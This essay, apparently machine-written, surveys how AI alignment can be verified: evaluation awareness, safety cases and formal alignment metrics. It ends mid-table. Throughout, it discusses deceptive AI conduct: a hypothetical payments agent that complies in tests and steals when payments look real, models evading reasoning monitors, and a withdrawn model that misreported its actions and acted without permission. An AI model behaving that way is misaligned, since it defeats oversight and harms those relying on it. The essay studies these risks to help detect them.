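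Evaluation awareness has since become more common in at least one company's models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures from Anthropic's audits. In these audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

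| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

OpenAI's newer models provide similar evidence, though without comparable numbers. The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

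These figures don't show how much worse the models would behave if they believed the tests were real situations. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. A model that believes it is being tested could act more carefully, or it could treat a dangerous action as harmless because nothing seems to be at stake. Leike's evidence from Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that this awareness doesn't necessarily hide bad behaviour, but each new model needs its own measurement. The quantity to measure is what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

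### Different aims behind the same behaviour

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats how serious the problem could get as a question of identifiability, which is whether a given kind of data could ever single out one explanation.

The setting has an agent whose aims, θ, determine how it acts. Its policy π(*a* | *h*, *z*) gives the probability of each action *a*, given the interaction so far, *h*, and any clue *z* about whether this is a test. An evaluation *E* produces data, and the agent's aims determine the probability *P*(*D*) of each possible dataset *D*. Two sets of aims, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent under *E* if

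*P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*) for every dataset *D* that *E* can produce.

Behaviour verifies θ only if no other θ′ satisfies this equation. According to the theorem, when an agent may use clues about the test and the evaluation is finite, compliance narrows the agent's aims only to a class of possible sets, some of which may produce very different behaviour outside the test.

Test data cannot always distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one. For example, suppose one payments agent, Honest, always waits for approval. Another, Patient, waits for approval whenever the bank looks simulated, and otherwise sends some of the money to its own account. If Patient always recognises a simulated bank, the two agents produce identical test data, and no method of scoring that data can tell them apart. Related theorems set limits on any verifier that can only query a system.

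Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to behave differently depending on whether the prompt was explicitly labeled as part of an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the label was explicit and less reliably when it was indirect. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this difference, without any harmful content. The example shows that such systems can exist but not how often normal training produces them, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

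The theorem shows that the data cannot exclude Patient, but this doesn't make it probable that the agent is Patient. Data also can't exclude the possibility that a colleague of thirty years is planning to rob the company, but most people would still trust the colleague because of what they know about colleagues. Knowledge of how training works might justify similar trust in an AI, but it would have to come from somewhere other than the behavioural tests.

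A company also doesn't need to know the agent's exact aims, such as whether it prefers odd invoice numbers to even ones. It needs every member of the indistinguishable class to follow the payments rule. But Patient breaks that rule, so the tests don't meet even this weaker requirement in this case.

The most important assumption concerns the clues. Santos-Grueiro's definition of awareness requires only that the clue have some correlation with testing. For two agents to produce exactly the same data, though, Patient must never slip up in a test, and with unreliable clues it sometimes will. Suppose Patient steals with probability *q* when a payment looks real to it, and a test payment looks real with probability ε. Its failure rate in tests is then ε*q*. If *n* independent tests show no failure, the rule of three gives ε*q* ≤ 3/*n*, and therefore

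*q* ≤ 3/(ε*n*).

With ε = 1, this is the original bound. With ε = 0.01, ten thousand clean tests bound the theft rate at 3% instead of 0.03%, and as ε approaches zero the bound disappears. So clean tests gradually lose their value as agents get better at recognising tests, and developers can recover some of that value by making tests harder to recognise.

Estimating ε from the Anthropic figures probably gives a far too optimistic result. If 43% of transcripts show awareness shaping a choice, then 57% don't, which would weaken the bound by a factor of less than two. But the method may miss some awareness, and a scenario that offers a model the chance to do something terrible unobserved is the kind that looks staged, so ε may be lowest in the tests that matter most. A cautious agent could also deliberately lower ε by waiting for very strong signs that a situation is real, though it would miss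 some opportunities.

The result covers only evidence from behaviour, and Santos-Grueiro says that restoring verifiability would take information beyond inputs and outputs. One source is the inside of the network, and another is a control outside the agent, such as a gatekeeper that blocks every unapproved payment. The gatekeeper works the same way for Honest and Patient, so the company doesn't need to know which one it has.

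### How a safety case works

If clean test results aren't enough to show that a system is safe, developers have to combine them with other evidence, and someone has to explain why the combination is enough. A safety case is a document that gives this explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

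The document begins with a claim, then gives an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, with evidence for each. It should also list *defeaters*, meaning reasons the argument might fail, with a response to each or an admission that there isn't one.

Here is how one might go for the payments agent.

**Claim.** Over the next year, with its present weights and tools, the agent has at most a 1% chance of making any unauthorised transfer from the company's domestic accounts.

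The company's argument relies on a gate between the agent and the bank, a small program that releases a payment only if it finds an earlier, unused approval for that payee and at least that amount. An unauthorised transfer can then happen in two ways: the agent submits a payment without a proper approval and the gate fails to stop it, or somebody forges an approval or bypasses the gate. The company allows 0.1% for the first and 0.9% for the second.

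In 30,000 simulated payments, the agent never submits one without approval, so its rate of bad submissions is at most 1 in 10,000. Testers also send the gate 3,000 bad payments and it blocks them all, so its miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two limits gives one in ten million per payment, or 0.1% over a year of 10,000 payments. For forgery and break-ins, the company has a security audit and its security team's opinion that 0.9% is a generous allowance for those risks.

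The $51,800 payment from the simulated bank would not have passed this gate, because the approval arrived four minutes after the agent sent the money. That is encouraging, but the case has at least four defeaters:

- The test invoices are all from last year, and the company has just started buying from suppliers whose invoices look different. The company can run more tests or exclude these suppliers from the claim.
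- The agent may submit bad payments mainly in situations that the gate also handles badly. The two rates then can't be multiplied, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about separate versions of a program.
- The agent may recognise the simulated bank. In the worst case, its 30,000 clean payments are worthless and it submits nothing but bad payments in real use. A gate that misses 1 in 1,000 would let through about ten a year.
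- The agent may mislead a manager into approving a payment. The specification counts such a payment as authorised, so the claim could be true while the company loses money.

A proof about the gate would deal with the defeaters about overlapping weaknesses and recognising the simulated bank. The gate is short and people wrote it, so they can check mechanically that it never releases a payment without a matching approval, assuming the approval records are accurate and the agent has no other route to the bank. The missed-payment part of the argument would then no longer depend on how the agent behaves. No further testing or proof against the same specification would remove the defeater about misleading a manager, because it is an objection to the specification itself.

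### How developers use safety cases now

Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, but safety cases for advanced AI are so new that the leading developers are still working out what to put in them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

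Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress if it does so too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article also notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people review the case and that each can veto the run. An urgent safety alert that nobody acknowledges in time should pause the run automatically.

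By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The approach relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. This is reasonable, but the layers multiply safety only to the extent that they fail independently. A model that can escape a sandbox may also be good at evading the sandbox's monitor.

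Outsiders have begun to check parts of the argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
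4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a lack of observed attempts means little if nobody would have noticed one. The claim about detection may already be in doubt, because OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

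Checks of this kind seem to be uncommon. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The upper limit on the share of papers citing such a check is about 30% by the rule of three and 27.8% by Navaie's own method.

Tests are most convincing when a model fails them. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking the user's permission, much like the agent that sent $51,800. OpenAI didn't need a theorem to conclude that something was wrong. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a precise version of this asymmetry for programs.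 It shows that watching programs can catch every violation of a prohibition but can't verify every program that obeys one.

### Confidence that rests on judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured as a safety case, though it isn't called one. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, two of them with sub-claims, and lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Confidence is expressed in words. The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and one about the training process rather than the model. In two of the four, such misalignment is "unlikely", and in the other two it is only "somewhat unlikely".

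Two kinds of evidence that each make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two that each make it "somewhat unlikely" can together make it "very unlikely" if they have different weaknesses. Suppose the two stronger checks would each miss hidden misalignment 20% of the time, and the two weaker ones 40% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four would miss it only 0.6% of the time. But if whatever gets past one of the stronger checks also gets past the rest, for example because the model recognises every test, the figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about independence, and nobody has measured how independent the checks are.

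An overall risk assessment can also change without a formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low". The company deserves credit for changing its assessment in response to bad news, but a reader can't work out how many more incidents it would take to reach "moderate".

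thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes": the company collects a lot of data and then decides. He thinks that the decisions are mostly good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also questioned the method of the August report while affirming that the risk is low, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. So the critics of the method don't necessarily reject its results, at least for now.

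Replacing the words with numbers would still leave some decisions to judgment. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold of two is exact, but METR's estimate runs from just below it to well above it, so someone still has to decide whether the threshold was met.

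Both proofs and safety cases need judgement, but a proof confines it to the specification and the assumptions, such as whether the payment provider respects the limit. A machine can check the rest of the proof. A safety case also needs judgement at each step that joins one claim to another, and a long case has many such steps. Writing the steps down lets critics attack a particular one, which is a real advantage over a company saying that it has thought a great deal about safety, but it doesn't make the steps correct. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's measures, even all together, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, and worries about relying on lists of risks, since a list covers only the risks somebody thought of.

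### Does a safety case need a metric inside it?

A safety case can do without a proof or a single score for alignment, but it probably still needs some metrics. The 3/*n* bound already depends on one, because somebody has to decide whether each test counts as a failure. If the judge catches only a fraction *s* of the failures, a clean record supports a limit of 3/(*sn*), so a judge that misses nine failures in ten makes the limit ten times higher. The top claim also needs a threshold, or whoever signs the document can decide what "safe enough" means.

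OpenAI seems to accept this for capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, an exact measure of how well a model predicts text, to help define the levels. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

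Perplexity could indicate when a company must produce a safety case, but it doesn't measure whether the model is aligned. To decide whether a model passes the first level, OpenAI would look mainly at how well people can monitor it. That property is useful and perhaps measurable, but while perfect monitoring would let people see harm coming, the model may still be disposed to do serious harm.

How formal the metric has to be depends on the claim. The payments rule sorts every logged run into passes and failures, and it also gives the gate a provable property. A safety case for "serves the company well" could include the directors' opinions, but until the directors agree on what counts as a failure, the company can't say how many of its *n* tests passed.

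## What a formal measure of alignment would have to measure

A measure of alignment first needs *faithfulness*, which means that a high score has to show that the system is aligned in the sense people care about. An exact measure can lack this. For example, a company whose directors can't agree on what counts as serving it well could score its payments agent on something easy to count, such as the share of bills it pays on time. The agent could then get a perfect score while promptly paying every forged invoice. Faithfulness is hard to achieve even before anyone trains a system to raise its score, which causes further problems.

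Leike's 2022 essay, *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, has a list of demands that works well as a test of faithfulness. A formal theory of alignment would have to:

1. define the problem precisely, in a way that researchers generally accept
2. cover tasks that the person being served can't understand
3. cope with inconsistent and biased preferences
4. extend to several people and several AI systems
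5. settle, or get around, the question of which parts of a complex system make up an agent
6. capture robustness and deal with inputs that come from a probability distribution
7. probably handle some stranger problems, such as a system that is part of the world it reasons about, or one whose goal differs from the goal of its training.

Researchers have proposed several formal measures of alignment since 2020. None meets all the requirements listed, but they fail different ones, and comparing their failures shows which parts of the problem are hard.

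### A judge for every outcome

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, start from a function they call an alignment verifier. It judges histories of the world, unlike the verifiers that certify systems. Given a sequence of states *s̄*, it returns *R*ₐ(*s̄*) = 1 if the history is aligned with human interests and 0 if it isn't. A system's policy, the rule by which it acts, makes some histories more likely than others. The resulting distribution *P* is δ-aligned if

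*P*[*R*ₐ(*s̄*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

A reward function is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy that comes within ε of the highest achievable reward produces a δ-aligned distribution.

In one example, the reward function for a fleet of self-driving cars penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement, which all seem reasonable things to penalise. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with no passengers to disturb the driving. The reward is close to its maximum, but anyone watching would judge the history a failure, so the reward function doesn't meet the definition.

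If somebody could write *R*ₐ as a computer program, the problem would be more or less over, because the designer could add an enormous penalty for every history with *R*ₐ = 0. Nobody can, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put a person in its place. They assume that a person who watches a history in a simulator can tell whether it is aligned. Under this assumption, if a person approves all of at least

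ln(1/ν)/δ

randomly sampled histories, then with confidence 1 − ν the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator. At 95% confidence this is just the rule of three, so the new definitions haven't made the evidence any stronger.

Making this assumption also means giving up Leike's second demand. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for making people happy, discovers that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and gradually makes them less intelligent through its conversations. Someone reading the transcripts would see cheerful people, but couldn't detect the decline if the simulator doesn't represent intelligence. The paper calls this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leaves it to future work. According to the paper, people will probably be able to verify the assumption only in narrow applications.

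The measure avoids the question of what counts as an agent because it evaluates the history of the world, regardless of which part of the system did what. But it also counts every unwelcome consequence of a technology as misalignment. If self-driving cars work perfectly and the drivers who lose their jobs riot, the history is bad and the cars count as misaligned. To avoid this, the paper narrows the definition to what happens inside the simulator, but the new definition counts too little as misalignment. The paper proves that any system that learns only from a fixed set of data is safe in the new sense, because the verifier has access to the data but not to the system's answers. A network trained to detect forged invoices could label every forgery genuine and still meet the definition. Few people would call that network aligned, though the theorem does express the useful fact that a system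 learning only from fixed data can't steer the world while it learns.

### A short exam

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define alignment by comparing what a robot achieves with what it could have achieved. Let *R* be the human's reward function. From a situation *s*, the best policy would earn a long-run reward of *V*\*(*s*), and the robot's policy π earns *V*^π(*s*), both measured by *R*. The robot is ε-value aligned if

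*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ ε for every situation *s*.

This definition is demanding because it requires the robot's regret to be small in every situation. Good performance in a thousand ordinary situations can't make up for terrible performance in one.

Checking every situation would take too long, so the paper looks for a test that, like a driving test, uses a few questions to show whether any given robot is aligned. It assumes that the human and the robot describe the world with the same features, φ(*s*), and that each one's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights *w* for the human and *w′* for the robot. It also assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always acts to maximize its own reward.

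The robot's answer to a question such as "would you rather A or B?" then gives a linear inequality on its weights *w′*. If it prefers B, then *w′* · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0, where Φ adds up the features along each course of action, counting later ones for less. Each answer rules out some possible weights. The robot passes if its answers leave only weights for which all its best policies are also best for the human.

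In one example, a robot crosses a grid where the reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify its alignment: whether it prefers going to the goal over visiting more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares over blue ones. Any rational robot that bases its reward on the same features and answers both correctly is provably aligned on that grid.

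Two questions can prove this much only under strong assumptions. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation, exact verification is impossible, since the robot might do something else when asked again. Brown and colleagues also tried a simulated driving task in which the questions compared whole trajectories. When a computer with a known reward function stood in for the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

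Real preferences can fail to fit the framework at all. Suppose a director prefers paying suppliers early to paying on time, prefers paying on time to paying late, and prefers paying late to paying early. The three answers require

*w* · (E − O) > 0, *w* · (O − L) > 0, *w* · (L − E) > 0,

where E, O and L are the features of early, on-time and late payment. The left-hand sides add up to zero, so no weights satisfy all three inequalities. The region of passing weights is empty, and every agent fails the exam, including one that does exactly what the director asks each time. Software that infers weights from many answers can smooth over an occasional slip, but it can't do much about a settled inconsistency.

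The exam also has trouble with an agent like Patient, which follows the rules when the bank looks simulated and steals when it looks real. Patient's aims depend on a feature that isn't on the company's list, so the proof doesn't cover Patient. Patient could also lie about its preferences.

### Distances between reward functions

Many AI systems learn from a reward function that another system has inferred from people's judgements. It would be useful to know how far the learned reward function is from the true one, but comparing their values directly doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values without changing the behaviour, while a reward function with very small values is numerically close to its negative, which rewards the opposite behaviour.

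*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes its two stages. The first removes potential shaping, a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Designers add such bonuses to encourage progress. The bonuses cancel out along any path, so they leave the best policies unchanged. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two resulting reward functions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores differences of scale. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a strict metric, because two different reward functions can be at distance zero. That is desirable here, since such functions lead to the same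 behaviour.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, ask for more. They want the distance to limit how much can go wrong. Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward a policy π earns on average under the true reward function *R*₁, and *J*₂(π) the total under the learned one, *R*₂. Suppose somebody moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that *R*₂ rates at least as highly. A distance *d* is sound if, for some constant *U*, the loss is always limited by

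*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂).

The middle term is the range between the best and worst policies, so the loss is measured relative to that range. The distance is complete if some such move also loses at least *L* times the same product, for another constant *L* > 0. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low regret, and completeness means that low regret requires a small distance. Both words have similar meanings when applied to a verifier.

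A STARC distance strips out every difference that can't affect how policies rank, scales each reward function to a standard size, and measures the distance between the results. Here is a small case. The payments agent repeatedly chooses between waiting, paying an approved bill and paying an unapproved one, and the true rewards are (0, 1, −10). With only one situation, stripping out the irrelevant differences amounts to subtracting the average. One then scales each list to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them:

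| Learned rewards for waiting, approved, unapproved | Distance from (0, 1, −10) |
|---|---|
| (0, 100, −1000) | 0 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0.22 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.95 |

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a value near 0 on this scale means that the two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means they rank them in nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

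The learned rewards in the middle row rank the three options correctly, but an agent using them can still choose badly when it is unsure of the outcome. If an approval has a 50% chance of being invalid, paying is worth −4.5 on the true scale and 0 on the learned one, so the agent is indifferent between paying and waiting. It could lose 4.5 out of a range of 11, or 41%. The theorem is still correct, because the constant *U* can be well above 1. A company would need to know *U* before it could tell whether the middle row's 0.22 was small.

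Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its bound on regret depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the choice of policy hardly matters. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same norms. They also prove that any other sound and complete distance must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so there isn't much left to improve in theory.

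In larger environments, testers have to estimate the distance by sampling. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 instead of the true value of 0, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but they are not reliable limits on regret.

A more basic problem with using STARC to measure alignment is that someone has to supply the true reward function, and people who could write it down would train on it directly. STARC distances are more useful in theory, where a researcher can try to prove that a learning method will produce a reward function close to the true one, whatever the true one is. Even then, the proof would cover only the reward function, and the trained agent may have picked up some other goal.

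### Many requirements instead of one

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, have since given up on finding one function that captures what people want. In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), they use a large collection of specific requirements and ask whether a system that meets the ones in its training also meets those it has never seen. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on training examples extends to new ones.

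Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, *D*, τ):

- ℓ is a loss, a number for how badly the system does on an example
- *D* is a distribution of examples to test it on
- τ is a threshold, the highest average loss that is acceptable.

The paper calls each triple a "proxy". For the payments agent, one requirement could use ordinary invoices, with a loss of 1 for each late payment and a threshold of 0.02. Another could use forged invoices, with a loss of 1 for each one the agent pays and a threshold of 0.001.

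The requirements come from a distribution 𝒯, which gives each a weight. The aim is to find a system *h* that minimises

P₍ℓ,*D*,τ₎∼𝒯 [ E*ₓ*∼*D* ℓ(*h*, *x*) > τ ].

The inner part is the system's average loss on one requirement, and the whole expression is the weighted share of requirements the system violates. Once an agent pays fewer than 2% of bills late, paying even more promptly doesn't improve its score, so extra promptness can't make up for paying forged invoices.

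The paper's motivating example is a driving system that learns to imitate people. Suppose model A's average prediction loss is 0.001 lower than model B's in ordinary driving, but 10 higher when there is a hazard. If hazards occur in one moment out of 100,000, they add only 0.0001 to A's average loss relative to B's. A therefore gets the better score, even though it is much more likely to hit somebody. If there is a separate requirement for hazards, A fails it no matter how rare they are.

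### How much testing this takes

To check whether a trained system generalises, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother score. Losses and thresholds all lie between 0 and 1. If *r* is the system's average loss on a requirement, the requirement contributes (*r* − τ)² when *r* exceeds τ, and nothing otherwise. *R*(*h*; 𝒯) is the average over all requirements and *R*(*h*; 𝒯ₜᵣ) the average over the training ones. The misalignment gap is

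*G*(*h*) = *R*(*h*; 𝒯) − *R*(*h*; 𝒯ₜᵣ).

A small gap is good news if the training score is also small, but not by itself, because a system that is equally bad on both sets has a gap of zero.

The first validation theorem gives enough tests to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Testers draw *N* fresh requirements and try *k* fresh examples on each, then do the same with *N* random picks from the training requirements, where

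*N* = ⌈8 ln(4/δ)/ε²⌉ and *k* = ⌈1/ε⌉.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/0.05) = ln 80 ≈ 4.382. So *N* is 35.056/0.01, rounded up to 3,506, and *k* is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

These numbers come from two sources of error. Using only *N* requirements introduces random variation, which with high probability is at most

√(ln(4/δ)/(2*N*)) ≈ 0.025.

Using *k* examples per requirement introduces a bias of at most 1/(4*k*), which is 0.025 for *k* = 10. The bias exists because the squared term counts an average loss that is above the threshold by chance but gives no credit for one that is below it. For example, if a system's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is one half, the system meets the requirement, but its average loss over ten examples will often exceed the threshold. The two errors add up to 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the difference between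 them.

An error of 0.1 is large on this scale. Even if the system does perfectly on its training requirements and the estimated gap is zero, the true average could still be 0.1, which is what a system would get if it violated one requirement in ten as badly as possible. With ε = 0.01, the same method takes about 70 million examples, a thousand times as many as with ε = 0.1. With a method that makes many rough assessments and a few careful ones, the number grows by a factor of only about a hundred. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

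The requirements may be harder to produce than the examples. The test needs 3,506 of them, drawn independently from the same source and never used in training. A company's lawyers would need a long time to write that many. The paper suggests that an AI agent could generate them, but notes that the agent might have the same blind spots as the system under test. The system also has to stay fixed. If developers change it in response to the results, they need new tests or a different analysis.

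A second certificate requires fewer examples. Testers draw fresh requirements and accept the system only if it passes every one. To show, with δ = 0.05, that the system misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1, they need 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. The 600 comes from the rule of three, doubled because each check is guaranteed only a 50% chance of catching a serious violation. A system that misses more than 1% of requirements by that much has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test may also reject good systems, since one exactly at a threshold can fail by chance.

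### What an average over requirements can hide

Aligned-PAC prevents an average over moments of driving from masking a rare hazard. But the objective is an average over requirements, which can also mask a catastrophe.

Suppose the company has 10,000 equally weighted requirements, and one is that the agent never empties the company's main account. An agent that violates only this one violates 0.01% of the requirements. A test with 3,506 fresh requirements would leave this one out about 70% of the time, and the 600-requirement certificate would leave it out about 94% of the time. A passing result on either would be correct, because the agent's average violation is small, even though emptying the account bankrupts the company.

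Giving that requirement more weight could make the score faithful, but only if someone already knows which failures would be catastrophic and weights them accordingly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that the weights determine how much each requirement matters and that all their guarantees depend on these weights.

The alternative is to score a system by its worst violation,

maxᵢ (*rᵢ* − τᵢ),

so that nothing can compensate for an emptied account. The paper has a result of this kind for the training requirements. A procedure called proxy-boosting trains a series of models, gives more weight after each round to the requirements that the latest model did badly on, and finally picks one of the models at random for each task. If some system could meet every requirement with room to spare, and each round of training works well enough, the mixture meets all the training requirements. The cost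 could be high. For 1,000 requirements and a reliable improvement of 0.1 per round, the theorem calls for about 32,000 rounds, each of which trains a model, although fewer may do in practice. The guarantee also concerns the mixture's average behaviour, so some of the models in it may be bad.

Sampling cannot extend a worst-case score to requirements that nobody has written, because the sample may miss the one a system does worst on. A single badly worded requirement can also make every system fail, and if two requirements conflict, no system can pass. Worst-case scoring is therefore best for a short list of carefully checked prohibitions. An average is more sensible for the thousands of smaller requirements for doing a job well, where a few mistakes by the agent or in the requirements do little harm.

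### The objection that there is no fixed target

All these measures need someone to supply the standard of good behaviour. This standard is the verdict *R*ₐ in the 2020 paper, the human's reward function in the exam, the true reward function in STARC and the distribution 𝒯 in Aligned-PAC. Aligned-PAC comes closest to meeting Leike's demand about several people, because each director could contribute requirements, but the weights determine how much each director counts. Großmann argues that no sufficiently stable standard exists, and separates three problems of specification.

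The *normative* problem is to decide what the target should be. People's values conflict, and improving a system by one standard can make it worse by another. Even narrow cases require a decision. Researchers who wanted to remove gender bias from a language system deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". This seems right, but someone has to judge which associations are harmful stereotypes, because no measurement can determine that.

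The *epistemic* problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. Behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want. As for consequences, Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability could now help somebody do harm. Nobody could have accounted for the pathogen in a specification written beforehand.

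The *dynamic* problem is that the target moves, and the system itself may move it. Großmann calls this performative target shift. On a small scale, an agent at the company that sends its managers 300 approval requests a day may lead them to approve everything without reading it. The agent then complies perfectly with the payments rule, but approval no longer means that a manager has read the request, as it did when the rule was written.

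Großmann concludes that safety has to be an ongoing process. The three problems show that no formula written today could capture human values in general, but they are weaker objections to a formula with a more modest target.

### Formalising the prohibitions

One reply is to start with a few narrow prohibitions, as Tegmark and Omohundro plan to, and leave human values for later. Großmann accepts that a narrow target, such as a rule that restricts an agent to approved actions, can be explicit.

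The rule "never sends unauthorised money" largely avoids all three problems. The directors may disagree about whether to pay a struggling supplier early, but none of them wants the agent to send money without permission. The company can check its records to see whether an approval came first, without predicting what will happen next year. When the rule has to change, the company can issue a new, dated version. The managers who approve everything are still a gap, though the company can narrow it with another rule that limits how many requests the agent may send.

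This approach gives up much of what "alignment" suggests. A perfect score would show only that the system respects the listed prohibitions, and the example of the empty cars on the highway shows how much a reasonable-looking list can leave out. The approach also meets Leike's second demand less well, because a prohibition is useful only if somebody can tell when the system has broken it. A log can show whether the system broke a rule about payments, but not whether it broke Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that biochemical designs must be safe for humans.

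### Formalising a procedure

Another reply is to formalise a fair way of choosing the target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and don't need to discover the true moral principles for AI. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). As Großmann summarises it, they accept that values are plural and propose to align AI with principles that a fair process produces.

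Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only shifts the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree about nearly everything often accept the result of a vote they lost. A procedure is also much easier to write down exactly than "serves the company well". The directors could agree that early payments over $10,000 need a majority vote, and a machine could check whether the vote took place.

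Voting has well-known trouble of its own. Suppose three directors rank the options for paying a supplier:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | on time | late |
| B | on time | late | early |
| C | late | early | on time |

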